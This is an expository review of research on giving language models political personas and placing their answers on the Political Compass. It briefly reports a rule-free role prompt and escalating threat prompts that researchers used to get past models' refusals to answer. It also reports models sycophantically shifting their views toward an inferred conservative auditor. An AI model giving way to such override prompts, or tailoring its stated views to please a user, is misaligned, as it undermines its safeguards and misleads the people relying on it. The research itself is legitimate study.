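# Simulating political viewpoints in language models with compass-based personas

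## The political compass and role prompts for language models

Political persona simulation is a method for studying language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher gives a model a short description of a person, asks it to answer political questions as that person, and records the answers. For example, in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the description "a Brazilian parent who advocates for shows with strong female protagonists" and the statement "The rich are too highly taxed". Each model had to answer strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree. They repeated the request with 61 other statements, and the 62 answers together gave one point on a map of political views. They did this for 200,000 descriptions.

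Researchers call such a description a persona. It can be a single phrase or several paragraphs. The Brazilian parent's description doesn't mention taxes, so the answer depends on what the model associates with such a person, the views it would express without the persona, or both. Much of the research on political personas is an attempt to separate these two influences.

### What the model receives

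Developers usually train a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to continue text by predicting the next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which may answer a question or follow it with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. In the second stage, developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies, and often on people's ratings of its replies. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which treats its input as a request to carry out.

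Persona experiments nearly always use instruction-tuned models, partly for a practical reason. When Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared these with base models in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, the base models often failed to return a usable answer, so the researchers had to compute the probability of each permitted answer and take the most likely one.

Chat systems divide a model's prompt, the text it receives, into two parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions, normally written by the company that runs the service and often hidden from the user. The user prompt is the message the user types. A persona can go in either. Bernardelle and colleagues put theirs in the user prompt, after the statement, with the instruction "Respond taking on the perspective of the following persona". Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability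 in LLMs via Political Axes*, put theirs in the system prompt, as 70 to 250 words addressed to the model as "you". The choice affects what an experiment can show about real products, since any user can write a persona into the user prompt, but mostly operators and developers control the system prompt.

A persona prompt consists of a persona, a task and the permitted form of answer. Removing the persona leaves the other two. Sakhawat and colleagues, for example, used no personas but still told their models that they were answering "a standardized political attitude survey for academic research" and fixed the permitted answers. A model's default position is the point it reaches under such a prompt, with no persona but with some instructions.

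### The compass

These experiments use the political compass, which has two axes. The horizontal, economic axis runs from left (collective provision, regulation, redistribution) to right (free markets). The vertical, social axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian. Both go from −10 to +10, with left and libertarian at the negative ends. On the compass, "libertarian" refers to personal freedom from the state and from traditional authority. In American politics the word usually implies support for free markets, but here it does not, so "libertarian left" is not a contradiction.

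The two axes divide the map into four quadrants: authoritarian left, authoritarian right, libertarian left and libertarian right. The economic statement about taxing the rich and a social one, "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children," are enough to show how they differ. Someone who agrees with both leans to the authoritarian right, and someone who rejects both leans to the libertarian left, though two answers are thin evidence. Someone who would tax the rich more and approves of spanking fits the authoritarian left, and someone who opposes both the higher taxes and spanking fits the libertarian right.

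A respondent's actual position comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. Bernardelle and colleagues group them by theme: 7 on national and global matters, 14 on economics, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider social attitudes, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. The statements cover familiar political disputes, such as abortion and the death penalty, but also less obviously political claims, such as that astrology "accurately explains many things" and that abstract art is not art.

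None of the compass test's 62 statements has a neutral answer, so a respondent with no opinion about abstract art must still take a side. Bućan and colleagues used a different questionnaire, with 70 statements and a neutral option, and without a persona their models chose "neutral" in about 38 per cent of answers. For one model, Qwen3.6 Max Preview, the figure was 82 per cent. The compass test would require a mild or strong opinion in each of these cases.

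The political compass test has been on a public website since 2001 and did not come out of political science. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) credits it to a company, Pace News Ltd. The owners keep the scoring formula private, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed it from the site's output in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). They know of no substantial revision to the statements or the scoring since the launch, and they see no reason to think that the centre of the map is where the average citizen of any country stands.

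Researchers still use the test, mostly for practical reasons. Its two axes separate positions that a single left–right line would merge. Earlier studies used the same test, so results can be compared. One-word answers also take little compute to generate. Bernardelle and colleagues used 200,000 personas and 62 statements, which makes 12.4 million prompts for each model. They could not have run that many if every reply had been a paragraph.

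### Where models land without a persona

This work began with the finding that most models, given no persona, fall in the libertarian left. That finding appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In an early 2023 study, Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte gave ChatGPT 630 statements from the Political Compass Test and two voting-advice applications, which are websites that match voters to parties. As Bućan and colleagues recount, the answers were consistently pro-environmental and left-libertarian.

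More studies with the compass test followed in the same year, and *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) catalogues them. Rutinowski and colleagues typed the test into ChatGPT by hand ten times and got a position of about (−6, −6), with the economic score first. Feng and colleagues tested 14 models and placed a sibling of ChatGPT's model at about (0, −4), libertarian but economically central. The two teams used different models and different methods. One team forced a choice among the fixed answers, while the other let the model write freely and used a second program to classify the reply as agreement or disagreement. It is hard to know how much each difference contributed to the six-point gap between the economic scores.

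*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) made the pattern look general. Rozado gave the test to 24 conversational models, whose average position was −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, which has similar axes, the models were again left of centre economically, but their libertarian lean was not statistically significant.

For the present state, the broadest audit with the compass test is the one by Sakhawat and colleagues, which covers 26 models available in late 2025. Each model took the test ten times. Of the 26, 25 landed in the libertarian left. The exception was Command R, from the company Cohere, which sits just over the line in the authoritarian left. These are the average positions of eight of the models:

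| Model | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 |

The 26 positions average about −3.7 and −4.3, almost exactly what Rozado found with an older set of models. Some of that agreement is probably luck, given the different prompts and models, but the averages show no sign of a drift towards the centre. Positions within the quadrant vary a good deal. Grok 4 is strongly libertarian but close to the economic centre, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is further from the origin on both axes than any other model in the audit. A follow-up run with seven models added one position in the libertarian right. No model in either run landed in the authoritarian right.

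Other questionnaires give similar results. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 43 models questions from two American survey programmes, the American National Election Studies and the Pew Research Center, instead of the compass. Most models came out centre-left or left. The team avoided personas, arguing that they obscure how a model behaves in ordinary use. But some models refuse political questions, and for those cases the team had a second prompt that told the model to pretend to be a character free of its usual rules. That prompt is effectively a persona, which shows how hard it is to collect a complete set of answers without assigning a role.

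*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six leading models lean left on three instruments, including the full political compass test. In May 2026, Bućan and colleagues found that six of seven commercial models were economically left and socially progressive on their 70-statement questionnaire. The seventh, Grok-4.3, was also socially progressive but slightly right of centre on economics.

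Researchers disagree on whether bigger models lean further left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models' answers with the positions of German parties, using the voting-advice questionnaire Wahl-O-Mat, and found the strongest lean in the larger models. Peng and colleagues found that size was a poor predictor. Results from Debevc and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. They counted how often a model's preferred answer pointed in the left or libertarian direction. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share rose with size from 50 per cent for the smallest model, which is what guessing would produce, to about 70 per cent for the largest. A small model may therefore land near the centre of the compass because its answers have little to do with the statements, rather than because they express moderate views.

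A model's default position varies little between runs or similar phrasings, but more when the method of collecting answers changes. In the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, a model's ten runs typically scattered by about one point or less. The team also tried ten opening phrases on seven models, and differences between models accounted for about 95 per cent or more of the variation in compass scores. This was a mild test, since the phrases were as similar as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". Llama 3 8B averaged (−3.7, −3.9) when it wrote out its answers, but (−1.0, −1.3) when the researchers took the most likely answer from its probabilities. Both points are in the libertarian left, but they are more than three and a half points apart. The quadrant therefore seems to be a solid finding, while the exact coordinates depend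 on the model and how it is asked. It is harder to tell whether even the quadrant reflects the model's own dispositions.

If models without a persona answer from one corner of the political compass, the next question is whether a persona description can move them to the other three. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test this on the compass at scale, using four small models and the same collection of 200,000 descriptions.

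### Four uses, and what each one needs

Political personas have four main uses, and an experiment that is valid for one can be worthless for another. Auditors want to know which positions instructions can get a model to express. Survey researchers hope to simulate respondents. Dataset builders want labels from more than one viewpoint. Developers of personalised systems, which adapt their replies to stored information about the user, need to test how far that adaptation goes.

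Suppose a model told to answer as a conservative farmer gives the most right-wing or most authoritarian answer to all 62 statements. An auditor can use this result even if no such farmer exists, because the auditor is studying the model. Bernardelle and colleagues similarly describe their personas as a stress test, not a sample of any population. The auditor does need to know that the political content of the description caused the shift in answers, rather than some accident of the prompt. Bućan and colleagues checked this on one model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, using a persona as long as their most extreme ones but without political content. It moved the answers by about 4 points on their 100-point scales, compared with an average of 38 for the extreme political personas.

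The farmer would be of no use to a pollster, because real conservative farmers disagree with one another and few of them hold the most extreme view on everything. Simulated answers must match real people's answers in their spread as well as their average. Bernardelle and colleagues' 2024 paper cites an encouraging result from 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported that a model could predict survey responses across demographic groups with high accuracy. But the personas must also occur in the right proportions, and PersonaHub, the machine-written collection used in both Bernardelle studies, was never meant to mirror a population. When the team sorted its descriptions by theme, the largest group, at 11.5 per cent, was about history and historians.

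Someone building a hate-speech filter needs thousands of posts labelled as hateful or acceptable, and careful people disagree about many of them. A model with no persona contributes one viewpoint, and personas can add others. But the farmer's 62 answers are poor evidence that this will work, because a model's position on a questionnaire may have little to do with how it labels text. Sakhawat and colleagues tested 26 models without personas and found no significant link between compass position and errors in labelling the slant of news articles. Researchers can test a persona by checking whether its labels differ from the default on posts that human annotators also disagree about, since differences on other posts are mistakes.

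In a personalised system, a stored profile describes the person the model is talking to, whereas most persona experiments instruct the model to speak as the person described. An assistant that knows its user is a conservative farmer may still change its answers, even though it has not been asked to impersonate one. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* reports that models' answers shifted to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. To be valid for personalised systems, an experiment has to resemble the product, with the kind of profile the product stores and a task its users actually bring, such as explaining a tax proposal. Bućan and colleagues point out that a system can infer a profile from a user's past conversations and then refine it automatically, in which case nobody wrote it and the user may have no way to read it.

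## How a political position is written as a persona description

The wording of a persona determines how much of its political content comes from the researcher and how much from the model. "A retired Olympic athlete" has no stated politics, so any politics in the answers must come from what the model associates with retired athletes or from its default position. "A right leaning authoritarian" states a political position and almost nothing else about the person. Researchers have used both kinds of description and several in between, and it is hard to compare their results without knowing which kind they used.

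### Descriptions collected for another purpose

PersonaHub, the persona collection used in both Bernardelle studies, began as a way to generate varied training material, such as mathematics problems, with language models. A model tends to repeat itself when it is given the same request many times. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by adding a person to the request. The model wrote a problem about fuel on a delivery route when the prompt included a moving company driver, and one about reaction rates when it included a chemist. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, needed an enormous number of personas for this but did not need to know their political views.

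Ge and colleagues got most of their personas from web pages. They showed a model a page and asked who was likely to read it, write it, like it or dislike it. For a clinical guideline on injections for children, the model described a paediatric nurse. The prompt asked for descriptions as specific as possible, and a detailed page tended to produce a detailed persona. This method misses people who leave few traces on the web, such as small children or beggars, so they then asked the model who would be in a close relationship with each existing persona. For the nurse, it described a chronically ill child, a colleague and a sales representative for a drug company. After six rounds, they removed near-duplicates by comparing the descriptions' words and then their meaning. That left 1,015,863,523 descriptions. The political studies use the 200,000 that they made public first.

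Some of the descriptions still show where they came from. One is "a politically active reader who relies on the magazine for unbiased reporting". The magazine was presumably the source text, but the description doesn't name it, so a model that later plays this reader lacks what would be the most politically informative fact about them. Another describes a community organisation, rather than a person, that wants legal help against water privatisation. This comes close to answering one of the compass test's statements, that it is regrettable that drinking water has become a branded product.

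These personas count as unlabelled because the researchers added no political words, but many have political content anyway. Bernardelle and colleagues mention a socialist historian from Oxford and a history student interested in anarcho-syndicalism. When they sorted the collection by theme, 11.1 per cent fell into a group whose typical words were "political", "law", "officer", "military" and "lawyer". So if an unlabelled persona shifts a model's answers, the cause may be an explicit political statement in the description, and one has to read the description to rule that out.

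Bernardelle and colleagues also cleaned the collection before use so that every description was in English and in the form "a so-and-so who...". About 95 per cent already began with "a" or "an" and needed only a lower-case first letter. GPT-4.1 mini handled the other 10,240, rewording 6,933 English descriptions and translating 3,307 from other languages, about a third of them from Chinese. The team instructed it to change the meaning as little as possible when rewording, and published the originals next to the cleaned versions so anyone can check. With 5 per cent of the collection affected, a few bad translations would hardly change the averages, but they could affect a study that picks out a handful of extreme personas.

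### Inserting a label

Bernardelle and colleagues used text substitution to give these people a stated political position. A program replaces the "a" or "an" at the start of a description with "a right leaning authoritarian" or "a left leaning libertarian" and leaves the rest unchanged. "A young mother who trusts their caregiver" becomes "a right leaning authoritarian young mother who trusts their caregiver", and a second copy gets the other label.

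The substitution produced bad grammar in 1,086 of the 200,000 cases (0.543 per cent), where the description didn't open with an ordinary singular noun. For example, a description that began "several nurses" would become "a right leaning authoritarian several nurses". The team kept these cases so that every persona would exist in all three versions. That seems reasonable, since the label is still clear in a clumsy sentence.

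Contradictions are a bigger concern. The same rule turns the Oxford historian into "a right leaning authoritarian socialist historian", which is grammatical and so wouldn't appear among the 1,086. When the label conflicts with the rest of the description, a strong shift towards the label may mean only that the model gave it more weight.

A great advantage of the method is that each persona serves as its own control, since only the label changes. But each label names a position on both axes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which word caused a change. If the young mother becomes more favourable to free markets, "right leaning" is the obvious cause, but "authoritarian" may also have right-wing economic associations. The word "libertarian" is a bigger problem because Americans usually associate it with support for free markets. Three of the four small models in the study moved to the right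 on economics when they received the left-libertarian label, and confusion over that word is one possible reason.

The labels also cover only two of the four quadrants, leaving the authoritarian left and libertarian right untested. In their 2024 study, Bernardelle and colleagues explained that right-authoritarian and left-libertarian positions are as far apart as the compass allows, but the two untested quadrants are equally far apart on the other diagonal. The later study gives a better reason. Models start in the libertarian left, so the left-libertarian label tests whether they can go further in that direction, and the right-authoritarian label tests whether they will leave that quadrant.

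A label can also come with numbers. *Practicing debating skills* (Verhagen, 2025), a teaching prompt from the University of Amsterdam, gives students a debating opponent defined by scores such as "Economically right (80)", "Libertarianism (70)" and "Progressive (50)". It also tells the model not to name its position, so that students can work it out from the arguments. Scores allow a separate setting for each axis, which a phrase like "right leaning authoritarian" does not. But without a defined scale, "Progressive (50)" could mean either the midpoint between conservative and progressive or a fairly firm commitment to the progressive side, and two models could interpret it differently.

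### Paragraphs written for the purpose

Bućan and colleagues used full paragraphs to describe the intensity of a political position as well as its direction. Their twelve personas cover four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three intensities each. Each persona pushes along one axis and takes no position on the other, so any change on that other axis can be recognized as a side effect. This is harder to do with a label that names a position on both axes.

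At the lowest intensity, the persona descriptions are moderate and hedged. At the highest, "The Revolutionary Economic Leftist" believes that the system makes every fortune a form of theft and that production is moral only when collectively owned. Personas in all four directions share a template and a range of lengths, so comparing the radical left with the hardline right, for example, is reasonably fair.

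A comparison between intensities is harder to interpret because the stronger personas, besides holding more extreme positions, are slightly longer, more certain and angrier. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that intensity changes the "rhetorical register" and that the strongest versions use "maximalist" language. "The Hardline Social Authoritarian" opens with "Order sanctified, control as salvation" and goes on to describe human nature as "dangerous, sinful, and weak". Few authoritarians would introduce themselves like that, and the description reads more like an opponent's summary of authoritarianism. A model that gives extreme answers in this role may be responding to the melodramatic wording as much as to the political position.

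The team's neutral control persona, "The Reflective Inquirer", rules out length as the explanation but not tone, because the character is calm as well as apolitical. It would help to add one persona that argues for a hardline position in mild language and another that is furious about something unrelated to politics. Without them, the three levels are best understood as steps in overall forcefulness, and the distance between them has no fixed political meaning.

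### Profiles and voter types

Gaps in a persona description are easier to notice in a form with compulsory fields than in a paragraph. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged debates on British politics among people and language models, and some of the models argued from a profile with such fields. These included core values, key policies, the role of government, economic philosophy, social issues, preferred media, trusted figures, style of argument and emotional triggers.

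A model filled in the form by writing a profile consistent with five political claims. The claims came from a store in which each had a left–right score from 0 to 100, predicted by other models. For a left-wing debater, a program kept claims with scores between 20 and 40 and selected the five closest in meaning to the debate topic. For a right-wing debater, it kept those between 60 and 80. The program then turned the finished profile into text for the debater's prompt, along with instructions to stay in character and use British English.

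Five claims about welfare or immigration don't show which newspaper someone reads or what makes them angry, so the model that fills in the form has to supply those details from its own associations. A structured profile moves this guesswork to an earlier stage, where a researcher can read and correct it before the experiment starts. The left-wing or right-wing persona could also change between debates, because when a debater spoke second, the program searched for claims close to the opponent's opening statement.

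*MatrAIx* (2026) presents 8.3 billion structured records in a common format with 1,290 attributes, and a million of them are available to researchers. Some records draw on biographies, reviews, surveys or self-descriptions. The synthetic ones come from statistical distributions, with rules about which attributes depend on one another and which are compatible. PersonaHub has nothing like this, and it is a real improvement for anyone who cares about proportions. However, compatibility rules that are too strict would remove unusual but real people, who are common in politics.

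Persona descriptions can also draw on published research on voters. *MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025) uses Democrat, Republican and Moderate personas to study how false claims change as people with different politics retell them. For the two party personas, it combines a dictionary definition of each party with descriptions of voter groups from a 2021 Pew Research Center typology, taken from Wikipedia's summary of the typology.

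Pew divided each party's supporters into groups because they disagree with one another, but Chong and colleagues combined four groups into a single role. Their Republican is therefore both a religious conservative who opposes legal abortion and a younger voter who is more likely to support it. Their Democrat wants both a stronger military and a smaller one. The description of the Moderate comes partly from a political science article and includes the statement that moderates are often described as "politically unsophisticated, uninformed, or ideologically innocent". This is part of a scholarly debate about moderates and hardly gives the model a point of view to speak from. All three roles draw on respectable sources, but the model still has to answer as one of several people, and which one may change from one claim to the next.

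### Moral values in place of political labels

Social psychologists have long argued that people's politics come partly from their moral intuitions. If language models have learned the same connection, a researcher could describe someone's morals and leave politics out of the persona. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Political Compass Test on 12 models, from small open ones such as Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.2.

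The personas are based on seven values. Five come from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The other two are the ethical theories of utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total benefit, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. For each value, the model took the test once as someone who endorses the value and once as someone who rejects it.

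The persona description had four versions, plus a baseline with no moral content. The simplest described the model, in one sentence, as strongly endorsing or rejecting the named value. The first-person version gave the model a completed moral questionnaire, with each item marked agree or disagree, and presented the answers as its own. The third-person version presented the same answers as somebody else's, and the model had to predict that person's politics. In the last version, the model played a political strategist and had to pick the compass answer that would most appeal to a voter with those morals.

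The researchers measured the shift for each value by subtracting the model's position when it rejected the value from its position when it endorsed it. These are the averages over the 12 models for two of the versions, with negative numbers for left and libertarian:

| Value | Questionnaire, first person: economic | Questionnaire, first person: social | One sentence: economic | One sentence: social |
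|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | −7.3 | −5.5 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | −6.5 | −4.3 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 | +1.0 | +8.6 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 | +2.9 | +9.1 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 | +0.8 | +7.2 |
| Utilitarianism | +2.4 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Deontology | −1.5 | −0.7 | −2.2 | +0.9 |

Care and fairness pull towards the libertarian left, while loyalty, authority and purity pull mainly towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. This matches what psychologists report about people. But each shift is the score when the persona endorses a value minus the score when it rejects that value, so it doesn't measure distance from the model's default position. Suppose a model scores −6 on economics with no persona, −6 with a persona that endorses care, and 0 with one that rejects care. The shift is −6, although endorsing care changed nothing. Since most models start in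 the libertarian left, much of the effect of care and fairness may come from the personas that reject them.

For loyalty, authority and purity, the single sentence moved models further on the social axis than the whole questionnaire, possibly because the name of the value works much like a political label. If a person "strongly endorses authority", it is easy to predict their response to the compass statement that a civilised society needs "people above to be obeyed". The strategist version had a similarly large effect, with a social shift of +9.3 for authority, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that it exaggerates the link between morals and politics. Because a strategist has good reason to exaggerate, this result is weak evidence of how the voter would answer.

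The two ethical theories gave weaker results. Nearly all models moved to the economic right when they endorsed utilitarianism through the questionnaire, but their directions varied more with the single sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every model moved in the same direction, agreement fell from 0.75 to 0.22. The results for deontology were unclear throughout. When GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how far the models' stated reasons drew on the assigned value, care scored about 4.4 in the first-person version and deontology only 2.1. The models may not have known much about what deontologists think about taxes, a subject on which deontologists themselves disagree.

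Yuan and colleagues also recruited 100 people and compared groups of 30 who leaned towards or against each ethical theory. People who favoured utilitarian answers were 0.8 points further right on economics and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who didn't. People who favoured deontological answers were further left and less authoritarian than those who didn't. These directions agree with the first-person results, which is encouraging, but the groups are small and the comparison covers only the two theories, not the five moral foundations, where the models moved most.

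### One target: the authoritarian left

The choice of method matters most for positions that models almost never take without a persona, such as the authoritarian left. This position is also ambiguous, because the compass's social axis combines obedience to the state with traditional morality. A one-party communist and a devout Catholic trade unionist might both be placed in this quadrant but disagree about religion in schools.

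Researchers can't request an authoritarian-left persona from PersonaHub directly. They have to run the questionnaire on many descriptions and keep those that land in the right quadrant, so which personas count as authoritarian left depends on the model being tested, and another model might place them differently. Adding a political label is far more direct. The substitution rule could produce "a left leaning authoritarian young mother" as easily as its other versions, but the label wouldn't specify whether she is a communist or a Catholic, so that would still be left to the model.

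A structured profile could distinguish an authoritarian left-winger from a libertarian one, because it has separate fields for the role of government and for social issues, but only if the researcher filled them in. Robinson and colleagues selected claims for their debates using a single left–right score, which doesn't make this distinction. The voter typology includes a group of older Democrats who want higher taxes, a bigger safety net and a stronger military, worry about violent crime and oppose more immigration. They are hardly authoritarians, but they lean that way. Chong and colleagues wrote a single persona for this group and three more liberal ones.

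No single moral value clearly leads to the authoritarian left. Deontology points there in the one-sentence version, but the models agreed too little for that to be useful. Combining fairness and authority might work better. If the first-person shifts added up, endorsing both would move a model by −3.6 on economics and +2.9 on the social axis. Yuan and colleagues tested the values one at a time, so nobody knows whether the shifts add.

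The most direct attempt is "The Vanguard Collectivist", a persona that Bućan and colleagues wrote for a smaller follow-up experiment. Its description combines left-wing economics with a powerful state in 200 to 220 words. Of seven commercial models, GPT-5, Grok-4.3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview moved to the requested quadrant, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite stayed closer to their default positions.

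The questionnaire in this experiment scores state authority and traditional morality separately, and the persona took no position on morality. All seven models gave progressive answers on morality, scoring above 60 on a scale where 100 is fully progressive. A companion persona, "The Order-Bound Capitalist", combined a powerful state with right-wing economics and also took no position on morality, but with this persona all seven models gave traditional answers, scoring between 20 and 39. All seven are progressive by default, which could explain the first result but not the second. Part of the shift may come from the questionnaire, where some statements count towards more than one axis, but the models probably also associate right-wing authority with traditional morals.

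Writing the morality into the persona helps only partly. In a second follow-up, Bućan and colleagues explicitly asked for a left-wing traditionalist, "The Faithful Distributist", and a matching right-wing progressive. On average, all seven models ended up further from these two targets than from the more familiar left-wing progressive and right-wing traditionalist.

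## How a persona's questionnaire answers become compass coordinates

Researchers place every kind of persona description on the compass in the same way. The model answers the 62 statements as the person described, and a formula turns the answers into two scores, which serve as coordinates. The coordinates depend on the persona and the model, but also on the wording of the prompt, the permitted answers and the formula.

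### One persona, 62 prompts

Bernardelle and colleagues fill in a template for each pairing of a statement with a persona, such as the Brazilian parent who advocates for shows with strong female protagonists. The template begins with an instruction to "evaluate a statement and provide a response based on specific conditions", followed by a list of the four permitted answers and a ban on commentary. Then come the statement, the instruction to take the persona's perspective, and the word "Output:", after which the model writes its answer.

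The prompt opens by mentioning "specific conditions" that it never explains. The phrase probably refers to the persona description, so it refers to nothing when there is no persona. This is a small flaw, but it affects the default position, which serves as the reference for all the other points.

Each statement goes to the model in a separate prompt, so the model can't see how it answered the other 61. This prevents the order of the statements from affecting the answers. In a 2023 study that *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* reviews, Motoki and colleagues presented the statements in 100 random orders and got substantially different results. The disadvantage is that only the persona's description can keep its answers consistent. A person who has just called the rich overtaxed may remember that when answering the next economic question, but the model playing the simulated parent can't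 see its earlier answer.

The model then answers under constrained decoding. Normally, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next, and a program picks one. Constrained decoding first rules out every token that can't belong to a permitted answer, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Bernardelle and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the program always picks the most probable remaining token. Repeating a prompt should therefore give the same answer.

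Suppose that, for the statement about taxing the rich, a model gives a 90 per cent probability to starting its answer with "I", probably as part of "I don't have personal opinions". It gives 5 per cent to "Disagree", 3 to "Agree" and 2 to "Strongly". The program rules out "I", which raises the other three to 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The study records "disagree", just as it would if the model had originally given "Disagree" 95 per cent. The data can't include refusals, hedges or "it depends", or show how likely the model was to give one.

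Choosing one token at a time can also distort an answer, because "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" begin with the same word. A nearly undecided model might give "disagree" a probability of 35 per cent, "agree" 25, "strongly agree" 21 and "strongly disagree" 19. The program picks "strongly" first, because the two answers that start with it total 40 per cent, and then continues with "agree". It records "strongly agree", although the two forms of disagreement total 54 per cent. This is probably rare for personas with clear views. Comparing the probabilities of complete answers, as Sakhawat and colleagues did with their base models, avoids the problem.

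The zero temperature itself seems harmless. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature and two other generation settings on four small open models and found almost no effect on the scores. The one exception was Falcon 3 7B, whose scores depended on the number of candidate answers explored in parallel.

Bernardelle and colleagues collected 12.4 million answers from each of seven models in each of three conditions (no added label, and each of the two political labels), about 260 million in total. Most of the small models took about seven hours per condition on one high-end graphics processor, or nearly 500 answers a second. The large ones took 40 to 60 hours on two processors.

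### A private scoring formula

The compass test combines the answers in a weighted sum. If a₁ to a₆₂ are the answers, the economic score is

x = c + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂),

where c is a constant and each w is the amount that a given answer adds or subtracts. The social score, y, has its own constant and weights. A statement can count towards one axis and have zero weight on the other. The weights also determine how much further "strongly agree" moves a persona than "agree", and whether bottled water matters as much as taxing the rich.

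The test's owners don't publish these weights. The encyclopedia article *The Political Compass* quotes a reply on their site, retrieved in January 2017, that cites "a strict policy against releasing this information". Kamal and colleagues instead sent completed questionnaires to the site's server and recorded the scores it returned. That was feasible for their 2,693 tests, but Bernardelle and colleagues' design produces 4.2 million.

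The alternative is to reconstruct the formula, as Debevc and colleagues did. If the score is a weighted sum, a researcher can submit one completed questionnaire and then resubmit it with one answer changed at a time. Each of the 62 statements has three alternative answers, so 187 submissions, including the first, would be enough to find the effect of every answer, apart from rounding.

Bernardelle and colleagues describe their scoring as weighted but give no source for the weights. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, reuse the prompt and write only that the four answers map directly to numerical scores. Both teams presumably relied on a reconstruction of the scoring formula. An error in it would move whole groups of personas, but anyone with another version of the formula could detect it by rescoring the models' answers, which Bernardelle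 and colleagues released.

### The case against forced choice

Before constrained decoding became common in this work, researchers had to rely on prompts to get models to pick an answer. Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies up to February 2024 that had given language models the compass test, and ten of them used prompts meant to force a choice. The team objects that an answer a model gives only under pressure is weak evidence about the model.

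To see how much pressure was necessary, the researchers gave ten models the 62 statements and the four options without telling them to choose one. They used the versions available in January 2024. Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and the small open model Zephyr gave no valid answers, and the other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 75.8 per cent of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model emphasised that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Only 6 were flat refusals, so a forced format mostly removes discussion.

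They then added pressure in four steps, from "Only answer with the label" to warnings that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral complied every time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the threats appeared, and GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers at any step. Because the same prompt worked on some models and not others, their forced answers were difficult to compare. Constrained decoding solves that problem but does not address the objection behind it.

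Small changes in the wording of the opening question also changed the scores. The team wrote ten versions and tested them on the two models that answered most reliably. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on a statement and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" the statement. For GPT-3.5, the extremes were (−1.5, −1.9) and (−3.2, −4.4). Both models stayed in the libertarian left, but these gaps are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's 2020 map. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral to 14.

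In the last experiment, the same two models wrote free text, such as a blog post giving their opinion of the statement. The prompt still told them to take a clear stance, and GPT-4 classified the results, matching human readers on at least 99 per cent of a sample. Compared with their usual multiple-choice answers, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. Most changes on economic statements were to the right, and most on social statements were towards the libertarian end.

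This one-way movement suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement. By my reading of the test, agreement is the left-wing answer to nine of the 14 economic statements, and many of the social statements, such as those on spanking and obedience, express an authoritarian view. A model that agreed less often would therefore tend to move right on economics and towards the libertarian end socially, even if its politics had not changed. When Hartmann and colleagues negated the statements in an earlier study, GPT-3.5 stayed in the same quadrant but looked substantially more centrist, which fits this explanation.

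Later work has supported parts of the criticism. Bernardelle and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, in which closed and open answers to the compass test again differed. They also cite *IssueBench* (2026), by Röttger and other colleagues, which replaced the questionnaire with realistic requests for writing help. It found persistent political biases across models, but these depended on the issue. Models therefore still show political leanings without the questionnaire, though a single point on a map may describe them badly.

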